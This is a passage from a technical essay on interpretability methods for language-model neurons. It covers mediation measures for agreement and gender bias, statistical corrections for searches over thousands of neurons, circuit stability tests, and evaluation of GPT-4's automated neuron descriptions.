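This happens because independent influences on the ratio tend to multiply instead of adding up, so a percentage share calculated on this scale is not very informative. In Vig and colleagues' results, the top 5% of neurons in a layer had average indirect effects of about 0.05 at most, while total effects were around 100. Even effects this small could combine to produce a total that large. If each of 97 neurons raised the ratio by 5% and the increases multiplied, they would together raise it about 114-fold.

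A few prompts can also dominate an average of ratios. If the edit doubles the ratio on nine prompts and multiplies it by 1,001 on a tenth, the tenth prompt accounts for almost all of the average change.

| | Nine prompts, each | Tenth prompt | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio − 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.69 | 6.91 | 1.31 |

The average of 100.9 isn't close to the result for any of the ten prompts. The average logarithm of 1.31 corresponds to a 3.7-fold increase, which is close to the result for most of them. A ratio can be enormous just because its denominator is tiny, so a few professions with a very improbable pronoun could account for much of GPT-2 XL's average of 225. Vig and colleagues divided by the original ratio to reduce the variation between prompts, and they used the logarithm of the total effect when they compared it with people's ratings of the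 professions. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the model.

Ratios also treat increases and decreases unequally. If a neuron multiplies the ratio by 10 on half the prompts and divides it by 10 on the other half, the proportional changes are +9 and −0.9, which average about +4, while the average change in the logarithm is zero. The two measures are nearly equal for changes of a few percent, so the difference matters more for large groups of neurons than for single ones.

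Log ratios have drawbacks of their own. A rise in probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, even though the model would hardly ever produce the word in the first case. The score also ignores all other words, so it can change a lot on a prompt where the model gives both *is* and *are* a low probability. Reporting the raw probabilities alongside the score would reveal both problems.

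The choice of measure affects whether a neuron seems to have a backup. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the log score regardless of the subject, and the scores are −1 for the singular prompt and +3 for the plural one. Its pure and total indirect effects are both 1. If *is* and *are* are the only options and the researcher measures P(*are*) instead, supplying the plural value raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.50 for the singular prompt, while removing it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.88 for the plural one. The smaller change for the plural prompt looks like the OR pattern, but it occurs only because the probability is close to its maximum. A difference between the two indirect effects is better evidence of a backup path if it also appears on the log scale.

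### Agreement in English

Finlayson and colleagues applied the same formulas to subject-verb agreement, swapping the subject's number in each prompt. Their ratio is the probability of the verb form that was wrong before the swap, divided by the probability of the form that was right. For each prompt, the total effect is the model's odds of the right verb with a singular subject times its odds of the right verb with a plural subject, minus 1. If the odds are 30 to 1 for *is* over *are* after *author*, and 50 to 1 for *are* over *is* after *authors*, the total effect is 30 × 50 − 1 = 1,499.

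When the verb directly follows the subject, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of GPT-2. An adverb between the two raised the effect, possibly because it signals that a verb is coming. A phrase or clause with another noun lowered it. The total effect multiplies the singular and plural odds, which hides any difference between them. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also reported the two separately for GPT-2 Medium. The preference for the correct verb form was stronger with plural subjects in every structure.

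Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effects of single neurons and averaged the top 5% in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects kept rising towards the last layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

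The position of the changed neurons may be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. If Finlayson and colleagues changed the neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession, then in "The author" the subject is also the last word, and its final layer feeds directly into the prediction of the verb. In "The author near the lake", the final layer at *author* has no route to the verb prediction, so its effect must be zero. One mechanism measured at one position could therefore produce both patterns. XLNet, which predicts each word from a separate placeholder, showed only one pattern, with effects near zero in the last layer for every structure. That fits the simpler explanation, although Finlayson and colleagues attribute it to XLNet's training on many different word orders.

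The swaps go both from singular to plural and from plural to singular, so an average over all the prompts also mixes a neuron's sufficiency for *are* with its necessity.

Larger models had lower peak effects per layer, spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues also found that structures that linguists would consider similar tended to share their top neurons. They chose layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium because the match was closest there, which makes the agreement look stronger than it would in a layer chosen in advance. With random weights, the indirect effects were tiny everywhere, so the architecture alone does not produce the patterns.

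### Agreement in five languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, translated these prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They used up to 200 sentences per structure and kept only nouns and verbs that are single tokens. They tested XGLM, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right, and multilingual BERT, which fills in a masked word, along with versions of BERT for each language. The neurons are again residual-stream coordinates, since their counts, 9,984 for BERT and 25,600 for XGLM, match the width of the residual stream times the number of layers, counting the embeddings as a layer.

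In every language, the pattern across layers differed depending on whether the subject and verb were adjacent. The BERT models always predict the verb at the masked position, never at the subject, so the position of the intervention cannot fully explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the model has two mechanisms or one whose result it uses in two ways. They also report that the top agreement neurons were mostly specific to one language, and that in English almost none of them were among the top neurons for common word pairs such as *police officer*.

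Changing part of a model can have a far larger effect than changing the whole. In multilingual BERT, the total effect of grammatical number was often close to zero, yet changing only the neurons with the largest individual effects produced an indirect effect in the hundreds, about 340 for the simplest English sentences. Adding the remaining neurons shrank the effect again, because many of them push weakly towards the wrong verb. An indirect effect can therefore be larger than the total effect, and saying that a neuron "carries 30% of the effect" can be misleading when other neurons have negative shares.

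Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's output underestimate how sensitive the model is to grammar. They may be right, but the experiment combines plural activations in the helpful neurons with singular activations in all the others. No sentence produces that combination, and it could account for some of the 340.

For the simplest English sentences, changing 1% of the neurons in BERT and multilingual BERT was enough to match the total effect, compared with 4.5% in XGLM and 17.5% in GPT-2. The researchers added neurons about 1% at a time in the BERT models, so 1% is the smallest figure they could have found. They warn against comparing these percentages between types of model, since the total effect is often a hundred times smaller in the BERT models and so is easier to match.

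### Other uses

By 2022, researchers had also used mediation analysis to study negation in models that combine text and images, and to study how methods for reducing gender bias change a model's internals. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller and colleagues published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, organises interpretability research by the kind of mediator each study uses.

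Ban and colleagues used it for a property of meaning. If Mia and Lin laughed, then Mia laughed, but if Mia and Lin pushed a rock, they may have pushed it together, so it is less clear that Mia pushed one. Linguists call a verb phrase like *laughed* distributive. The researchers replaced distributive verb phrases with ambiguous ones in 164 sentence pairs and measured how the odds changed that a model would reject the inference. Their formulas use logarithms and the total version of the indirect effect:

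> total effect = log(odds after the swap / odds before it)
>
> indirect effect = log(odds after the swap / odds after the swap with the neuron's old activation)
>
> direct effect = log(odds after the swap with the neuron's old activation / odds before it)

The last two always add up to the first, even with interactions, because they pair a total indirect effect with a pure direct one.

All six models accepted almost every inference, with or without the swap, so judging by accuracy, none of them appeared to distinguish the two kinds of verb phrase. But the total effect, measured in log odds, was significantly above zero in five of the models. It reached 0.86 in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, where the swap raised the odds of rejection about 2.4-fold.

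In that model, a single coordinate of the embeddings, changed at every token, had an indirect effect of 0.67, or 79% of the total effect. This is very large for one neuron, but it does not show that the neuron represents distributivity. The replacement phrases were drawn at random, so replacing *smiled* with *built a house*, for example, also lengthens the sentence and gives the verb an object. The neuron could be passing on any of these differences.

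## Searching many neurons and ruling out chance

The experiments described so far start from a neuron that someone has already picked, but a researcher looking for a plural neuron usually doesn't know which of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP hidden units to test. In a search through that many, some will look like plural neurons by chance.

### Four ways to find candidates

The table gives the rough cost of scoring all 36,864 units at one token position, using 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts.

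| Score | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Change in the neuron's average activation between singular and plural | 600 runs |
| Probe weight | How much a trained classifier relies on the neuron to predict number | 600 runs, plus training the probe |
| Gradient score | Estimated change in the output due to the neuron | 600 runs and 300 backward passes |
| Exact test | Actual change in the output after patching the neuron | 600 runs, then about 11 million patched runs |

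Activation differences and probe weights can show which neurons respond to number, but not whether a neuron affects the verb. Gradient scores take the effect into account. A backward pass through the network calculates how steeply the output would change if an activation changed very slightly, and it does this for every neuron at once. The score multiplies that slope by the neuron's real change:

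> gradient score = (plural activation − singular activation) × slope of the output

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that methods of this kind can score every component of a model with two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

The gradient estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the two inputs. Suppose a plural subject raises a neuron's activation from 2.4 to 3.6, and each unit of activation above 3 raises the preference for *are* by 1, while changes below 3 have no effect. Patching the neuron raises the preference by 0.6. But the slope is 0 at 2.4 and 1 at 3.6, so the gradient score is 0 using the slope from the singular prompt and 1.2 using the slope from the plural one. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope over a series of steps between the two inputs, which gives a score of about 0.6 here. Wu and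 colleagues refine this method by giving more weight to the steps in which the neuron's activation changes most.

Exact tests avoid the error but take far more compute, so a sensible compromise is to shortlist neurons with a score that is quick to compute and then patch those neurons. The shortlist may leave out neurons that matter, so failing to find a plural neuron this way is weak evidence that there isn't one.

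### When a ranking reflects the probe

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top few and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this accuracy can depend more on the probe than on the ranking. They studied the 768 residual-stream coordinates in three layers of multilingual BERT, using 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, and compared three rankings:

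- The linear ranking sorts neurons by their weights in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking comes from a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve. It adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the probe most.
- The mean-difference ranking sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between, for example, singular and plural words. It needs no probe.

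Antverg and Belinkov then tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe with each ranking, reversed rankings, and a random ranking. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with randomly chosen neurons, or even with those ranked lowest, than the linear probe was with the top neurons from its own ranking. Comparing only these accuracies would make the random ranking look better. The Gaussian probe was also better at memorising arbitrary labels for words, which raises a probe's accuracy without improving its ranking. The rankings were not arbitrary, though, since the three top-100 lists always had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance.

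One experiment tested which ranking picked neurons that BERT uses by shifting the top neurons towards their average for the opposite value of the attribute. It measured how often BERT then predicted the same word in a different form, such as *made* instead of *makes*. For grammatical number in Spanish in layer 12, this rate reached 40% with 80 neurons from the mean-difference ranking, 23% with 150 from the linear ranking and 16% with 140 from the Gaussian ranking.

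This comparison is biased towards the mean-difference ranking. The experiment shifted each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and the ranking sorts neurons by that same difference, so its top neurons were the ones that would move furthest. The shifts were also very large, up to eight times the difference for the top neuron. The result is good evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which neurons a model uses, but weaker evidence that mean differences are the best guide.

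### Selecting on one set and testing on another

The neuron that ranks first in a search will usually look stronger than it is. Suppose none of the 36,864 units has any average effect on the verb, but each one raises the preference for *are* on some prompts and lowers it on others. Each unit's average over a sample of prompts will then differ slightly from zero, say with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 36,864 averages will typically be about 0.2. A researcher who reports that figure is reporting chance variation in the sample, and the same neuron will average about zero on new prompts.

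To rule out chance, researchers can choose candidate neurons on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. The two sets should use different nouns and, if possible, different templates. Otherwise, a neuron that responds strongly to the word *authors* will show a strong effect in both. Researchers should also use the first set for any other choice that depends on the results, such as the token position or the number of neurons to change. Antverg and Belinkov, for example, used a separate development set to choose how far to shift the neurons.

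Using separate data also makes the statistics easier, because a researcher who takes 20 candidates from the first set only has to correct for 20 tests on the second.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

A test at the 5% level wrongly reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. For GPT-2 small, that means:

> 36,864 × 0.05 ≈ 1,843 false positives if no neuron has an effect

In 2009 Craig Bennett and his co-workers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found spots of apparent activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. Joshi and colleagues cite that study to argue that interpretability research faces the same problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, still lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once as something statisticians could develop. In the meantime, researchers can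 use several standard corrections.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A neuron in GPT-2 small then needs a p-value below about 0.0000014, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5%, but it will miss many weak effects.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method allows some false positives in order to find more real effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / 36,864, and accepts every neuron up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted neurons should be false positives. This is reasonable for making a shortlist, but not for supporting a claim about one particular neuron.

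A permutation test takes account of the fact that many neurons vary together. To test for a response to number, the researcher would:

1. Calculate each neuron's average activation difference between plural and singular prompts.
2. Swap the labels "singular" and "plural" in a random half of the pairs, recalculate all the differences, and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Accept the neurons whose real difference is larger than 95% of those maximums.

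Comparing each neuron with the largest shuffled difference corrects for all 36,864 tests at once.

### Resampling words and templates

None of these corrections helps if the researcher counts the same evidence several times. A GPT-2 with random weights has learned nothing about plurals, but its neurons still activate differently for *author* and *authors* because these are different tokens. The difference is positive for some nouns and negative for others. If a researcher puts 200 nouns into 10 templates and each noun produces about the same difference in all 10, the 2,000 pairs of prompts provide only 200 independent measurements.

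If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 across nouns, the standard error of the average is 1/√200, or about 0.07. A researcher who treats all 2,000 pairs as independent will calculate 1/√2,000, or about 0.02. At the 5% level, they will find a significant response to number in about 54% of the neurons, or 19,700, even in a model that does not encode number.

The bootstrap avoids this if it resamples nouns rather than individual prompts. To see how precise an average is, the researcher draws 200 nouns at random from their list, allowing repeats, takes all 10 prompts for each noun drawn, and recalculates the average. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. In a permutation test, they should likewise swap the labels for all 10 prompts of a noun together.

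Whole templates should also be resampled when estimating the uncertainty in a neuron's effect. If a neuron raises the preference for *are* by 0.6 in five templates and has no effect in another five, its average effect is 0.3. Resampling individual prompts gives a range of about 0.29 to 0.31, while resampling whole templates gives about 0.12 to 0.48. The wider range is appropriate for a claim about English sentences in general, because a new template could belong to either group. Even this range is rough with only 10 templates, so a researcher should also report the effect in each one.

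Language models seem to behave differently from one template to another. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts and identified the most important connections in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The templates fell into two groups. Prompts within a group relied on many of the same connections, while prompts from different groups shared almost none. In one case, connections that had encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when patched on another. The study examined connections between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than single neurons, but a neuron's effect could vary in the same way.

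### How large an effect is large?

The effect of patching a neuron on one fixed prompt can be measured exactly, so uncertainty arises only when the researcher generalizes to other prompts.

Testing whether a neuron has any effect at all is rarely useful, because the average effect is almost never exactly zero, and with enough prompts even a trivial effect is significant. If a neuron raises the preference for *are* by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between prompts, its average effect over 10,000 prompts is five standard errors above zero. This passes the Bonferroni threshold for GPT-2 small. But if a plural subject raises the preference by 4, the neuron accounts for 0.025% of that increase.

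It is better to compare the candidate neuron with other neurons. The researcher makes the same intervention on, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and counts how many have an effect at least as large as the candidate's. If 300 do, the candidate is unremarkable, whatever its p-value. If none do, the candidate is unusual, although this alone does not show that it represents grammatical number.

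The random neurons should resemble the candidate in everything except the property of interest. They should be of the same kind and come from the same layer, since a late neuron may affect the output more directly than an early one. Their activations should vary by similar amounts, because an intervention that barely changes a neuron's activation will have little effect on the output. If the candidate is a group of neurons, each random group should be the same size.

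One random group is not enough for a reliable baseline. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) set 2% of the MLP hidden units in a small Qwen model to zero and tested it on school mathematics problems. The unchanged model solved 30.7%. It solved 36.0% with random units removed, an improvement the paper attributes to chance, and 18.7% with units that respond to computer code removed. Removing the code units therefore lowered the score by 17.3 percentage points compared with the random group, but only 12.0 compared with the unchanged model. Using the random group as the baseline makes the damage look larger, although the paper describes effects measured this way as conservative. Averaging over many random groups would have given a more reliable baseline.

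Another control is to run the same search on a model with random weights. If it also finds strong plural neurons there, they must come from the prompts, the tokens or the architecture, not from anything the model has learned. Vig et al. and Finlayson et al. both ran this check and found almost no effect in the random models. The check is particularly useful for scores that do not involve the model's output. Joshi et al., for example, report that automatically written descriptions of features can score highly even when the features are random.

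### Grammar neurons in seven models

In their study of residual-stream coordinates, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected neurons on one set of data, tested them on another, and used random neurons as a control. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, they used 500 pairs to pick the 1% of neurons that responded most to broken grammar. They then set these neurons to zero and counted how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in the other 500 pairs.

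Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they removed a random 1% of neurons. The random figure is an average over four draws. They repeated the experiment with other percentages and another replacement value:

| Intervention | Drop with selected neurons | Drop with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
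| 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% set to a mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The selected neurons always did more damage than the random ones, but the advantage shrank from about 6 points to about 2 in the last two rows. At 5%, removing any set of neurons seems to harm the model so much that the choice matters less. In the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used an unusual mean, a single number averaged over every neuron in every layer instead of each neuron's own mean. This number was close to zero in five of the seven models, so the intervention was nearly the same as before. The extra damage from random neurons therefore probably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, and this result is weak evidence about what would happen if each neuron were set to its own mean.

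The results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 3.92 to 5.54 in four others. In DeepSeek it fell by 0.76 points, less than the average drop for random neurons across the seven models. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9. A claim that language models in general have neurons of this kind therefore rests mainly on two models.

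The two halves of each set share templates and vocabulary, so the test shows only that the neurons matter for new sentences of the same type. The random neurons matched the selected ones in number but apparently not in layer or activation size, which could explain some of the difference. The experiment also doesn't show what any single neuron does, because 1% of the coordinates is 768 neurons in GPT-2 XL and 1,310 in Mistral. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently a set of neurons turned up in both halves and how much damage its removal did, so finding the same neurons twice doesn't guarantee that they are important.

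### Language neurons: LAPE and CRANE

LAPE, a method that Tang and colleagues published in 2024, finds neurons that are active much more often in one language than in others. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can be active in a language without the model needing it. Their alternative works on MLP neurons in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and give each neuron a relevance score for each text. Relevance propagation calculates these by dividing the output score among the neurons of the last layer, then passing it back layer by layer while keeping the total the same.
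2. For each neuron and language, calculate the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few extreme values dominate.
3. Pick neurons with high kurtosis in the target language compared with the others.
4. Set them to zero and test the model in all three languages.

To summarise the results, Le and Li combine two ratios:

> precision = drop in the target language / (drop in the target language + largest drop in another language)
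>
> recall = drop in the target language / original score in the target language
>
> LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On multiple-choice tests, masking the same number of neurons each time gave these LangSpec-F1 scores:

| Target language | LAPE | CRANE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0013 | 0.3328 | 0.1270 |
| Vietnamese | 0.0000 | 0.4747 | 0.0603 |
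| Chinese | 0.0337 | 0.0779 | 0.1531 |

For Chinese, random neurons scored about twice as high as CRANE's, contrary to Le and Li's claim that CRANE consistently scores higher than LAPE and random neurons in every setting. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese test score by 1.6 percentage points and the Vietnamese one by 3.8, while removing random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3. Le and Li give no margins of error and don't say how many random groups they tried, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is, the experiment provides no evidence that CRANE found Chinese neurons.

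One possible reason is that kurtosis measures the shape of a distribution, not its scale. Dividing all of a neuron's relevance scores by 1,000 would leave their kurtosis unchanged. CRANE can therefore select neurons that contribute very little.

The English and Vietnamese results are stronger, but the scores mostly reflect how much overall damage the masks did. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6, which gives a precision of 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 of the random mask in the Chinese row. A score above zero also does not mean that the chosen neurons did better than chance. When a language model graded written answers instead, random neurons scored 0.44 for English and CRANE's neurons scored 0.53.

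LAPE did worse than random neurons for all three languages, which looks like a clear verdict against choosing neurons by their activations. Armstrong and colleagues accept that verdict, yet their own results count against it. They also select by activation, using the share of a neuron's average absolute activation that falls in one domain:

> share for Chinese = activation on Chinese / total of its activations on English, code, Spanish and Chinese

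In three models, setting to zero the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain made the model worse at predicting ordinary text from that domain. The average prediction error was 1.82 to 3.37 nats higher, depending on the model, than when random neurons were removed, so the typical probability of the correct next token was 6 to 29 times lower. The error on other domains hardly changed.

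The two studies used different models and different measures of activation. LAPE counts how often a neuron is active, while Armstrong and colleagues measure how strongly it activates. The difference in tests may matter most, because a model answering a multiple-choice question only has to pick a letter and may not need the neurons that help it write Chinese words. Le and Li's results show that LAPE's neurons mattered little for those questions, but selecting by activation could still find neurons a model needs.

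### Stability of the selected set

A reliable search should find mostly the same components when repeated on similar prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuit-search methods. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 100 components that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

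Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation between prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient scores, it often exceeded the mean. They conclude that a component's effect is not a fixed property of the component. The effect does vary between individual prompts, but averages are much steadier. With a standard deviation of half the mean, an average over 300 independent prompts would be accurate to within about 6%.

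The selected circuits were less stable. Over 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, the average Jaccard index was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. This is probably because many components score near the cut-off, so a small change in the average moves them in or out of the list. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples. Two lists of 100 components would have to share about 89 to reach that level. Wu and colleagues report that, when they drew new prompts from the same template, repeated searches agreed as often or more often with their improved gradient score.

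Technical choices can affect which circuit a search finds even more than the prompts do. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On a task about comparing years, one combination produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. On subject-verb agreement, the overlaps ranged from 0.53 to 1. But the circuits for subject-verb agreement gave a different answer from the full model on about three-quarters of the prompts, so a search can be fairly stable and still fail to find what produces the behaviour.

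### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for circuits that could also apply to groups of neurons. One test compares how closely a circuit and 100 random circuits each reproduce the full model's behaviour. The researchers conclude at the 5% level that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits only if it beats at least 96 of the 100. Larger random circuits make the test harder. Two published circuits in GPT-2 small, one for the names task and one for comparing years, still did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

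Three stricter tests ask whether a circuit is close to ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant connection, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove parts of them. They apply the Bonferroni correction across the connections they test.

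Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. The two GPT-2 circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the GPT-2 circuit for comparing years without making it less faithful. Two circuits from small transformers had mixed results. A circuit passes the first two tests when the data show no clear difference or dependence, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

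The results of their removal experiments also depended on the choice of random control. In all four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random sets could include parts of the circuit, one of the four no longer passed this test. Shi and colleagues also replaced activations in the two GPT-2 circuits with those from a paired prompt, which did more damage than replacing activations in the entire model. Mueller and colleagues found something similar in multilingual BERT, where changing a few agreement neurons had a larger effect than changing all of them. A large effect from removing a group of neurons therefore doesn't show that the group contains the whole mechanism.

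## Checking that the neuron carries the named property

Suppose a neuron has passed every test so far. Its activation at *lake* is higher with a plural subject, copying that activation into a singular run raises the preference for *are*, and hardly any random neurons have as large an effect. The neuron affects the verb, but "plural" may still be the wrong label. It could respond to particular words such as *authors*, or to a final *s*, or it could make *are* more likely whatever the subject is. To choose between these labels, a researcher needs prompts and output measures for which the labels predict different results.

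### Tests on which rival labels disagree

The noun *lens* is singular but ends in *s*, and *children* is plural but doesn't. A neuron that tracks number should activate strongly when the subject is *children* and weakly when it is *lens*, while a neuron that tracks the final letter should do the reverse. If the neuron activates weakly for both, it may respond only to *authors* and a few similar words.

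The output needs tests of its own, because a neuron can respond to exactly the right subjects and still do nothing except promote one word. The researcher can repeat the interchange on singular prompts and measure its effect on several pairs of words:

| Preference measured | If the neuron carries plurality | If it promotes *are* | If it suppresses words ending in *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *are* over *is* | rises | rises | rises |
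| *have* over *has* | rises | no change | rises |
| *are* over *were* | no change | rises | no change |
| *themselves* over *itself* | rises | no change | falls |

Verb agreement alone can't show whether the neuron tracks singular number or just a final *s*, because the singular verbs *is*, *has*, *was* and *writes* all end in *s*. Pronouns can distinguish the two. For example, "The robot near the lake repaired" can continue with *itself*, which is singular but doesn't end in *s*.

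Results for real neurons may fall between the columns. If the interchange raises *are* over *is* by 1.0 but *have* over *has* by only 0.2, most of the effect is specific to *are*, and averaging the two would hide this. An MLP hidden unit in the last layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, so it promotes roughly the same words on every prompt. For such a unit, the question is whether those words are plural forms in general or mainly *are*.

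### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

Writing rival labels by hand is slow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to automate the labelling by using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

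According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. OpenAI also acknowledged that the descriptions capture a correlation and leave out the neuron's effects on later layers. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences.

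Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored 0.8 or more. They wanted to know whether each neuron activates on everything that fits its description and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron activated, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description. Averaged over the 300 neurons, the results were:

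> precision = share of fitting phrases on which the neuron activates = 0.64
>
> recall = share of activating phrases that fit the description = 0.50

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired neurons with other neurons' descriptions at random, it was 0.00. The descriptions do contain real information, but the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and half of the phrases that activated them did not fit. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, so a description that fits only a neuron's strongest activations would score badly.

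The original scores did not predict the descriptions' F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). However, all 300 original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

Some of the errors suggest a better label. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron also activated on *Google* and *Facebook* after the word *on*, and it activated on weekdays only when they followed *on*. GPT-4 described another as responding to small or minor changes, but that neuron activated about as strongly on *drastic* and *enormous*. In most cases, though, the unexpected phrases were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group of their own. Researchers call neurons with several meanings like these polysemantic.

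### How a wrong label gets a high score

GPT-4's scores came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but whose description is "year 2000 and 2001". All five top passages contain "2000", so they fit the description. The error only shows up if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 does, the probability of this is:

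> 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

In the other 99.5% of cases, the wrong description can get a perfect score. A test in which half the phrases contain "2001" would give that description a precision of 0.5. The problem is less serious for common properties. Nearly every passage contains a plural noun, so five random passages would probably show that a supposed plural neuron activates only on the names of animals.

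Bills and colleagues credit one of their team, Leo Gao, with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why some scores can't detect this, using a neuron for pets. Their example also works for grammatical number. Suppose a neuron activates on *authors*, *children* and *lakes*, but not on *author*, *lake* or *near*:

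| Label | Share of activating words that fit | Share of fitting words that activate | Words that fit and activate, out of those that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns for people | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Plural nouns | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Nouns | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

If a researcher looks only at the words that activate the neuron, "nouns" seems to be a perfect label. If they look only at the words that fit the label, "plural nouns for people" also seems perfect. Only the last column identifies the correct label.

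Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on the scores used to judge how well a label fits a neuron. They made correct labels too narrow by removing half of the inputs that fitted, or too broad by adding random inputs until about twice as many fitted. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Five of the 18 scores passed, including ordinary correlation and F1. Correlation failed when they calculated it from the 25 inputs that activated the neuron most and 25 random ones, because it fell for only about 60% of neurons when the label was too broad. On a representative sample of inputs, it fell for 99.9%. Oikarinen and colleagues believe this failure explains why descriptions with such high scores did badly in Huang's tests.

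They also treat a polysemantic neuron as one that activates if any of several concepts is present. A label that names just one of those concepts is then too narrow. If a neuron activates on a concept only in certain contexts, a label that names the concept alone is too broad. The label for the weekday neuron seems to have both problems. Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement for a score. These scores all describe what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does.

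### Interchange intervention accuracy

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether neurons with a given description affect behaviour that depends on the concept. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical task, completing "The year after Y is". The model would read a base prompt, such as "The year after 2023 is", with the chosen neurons set to their activations on a source prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. Interchange intervention accuracy is the success rate:

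> accuracy = pairs on which the patched model gives the source prompt's answer / all pairs

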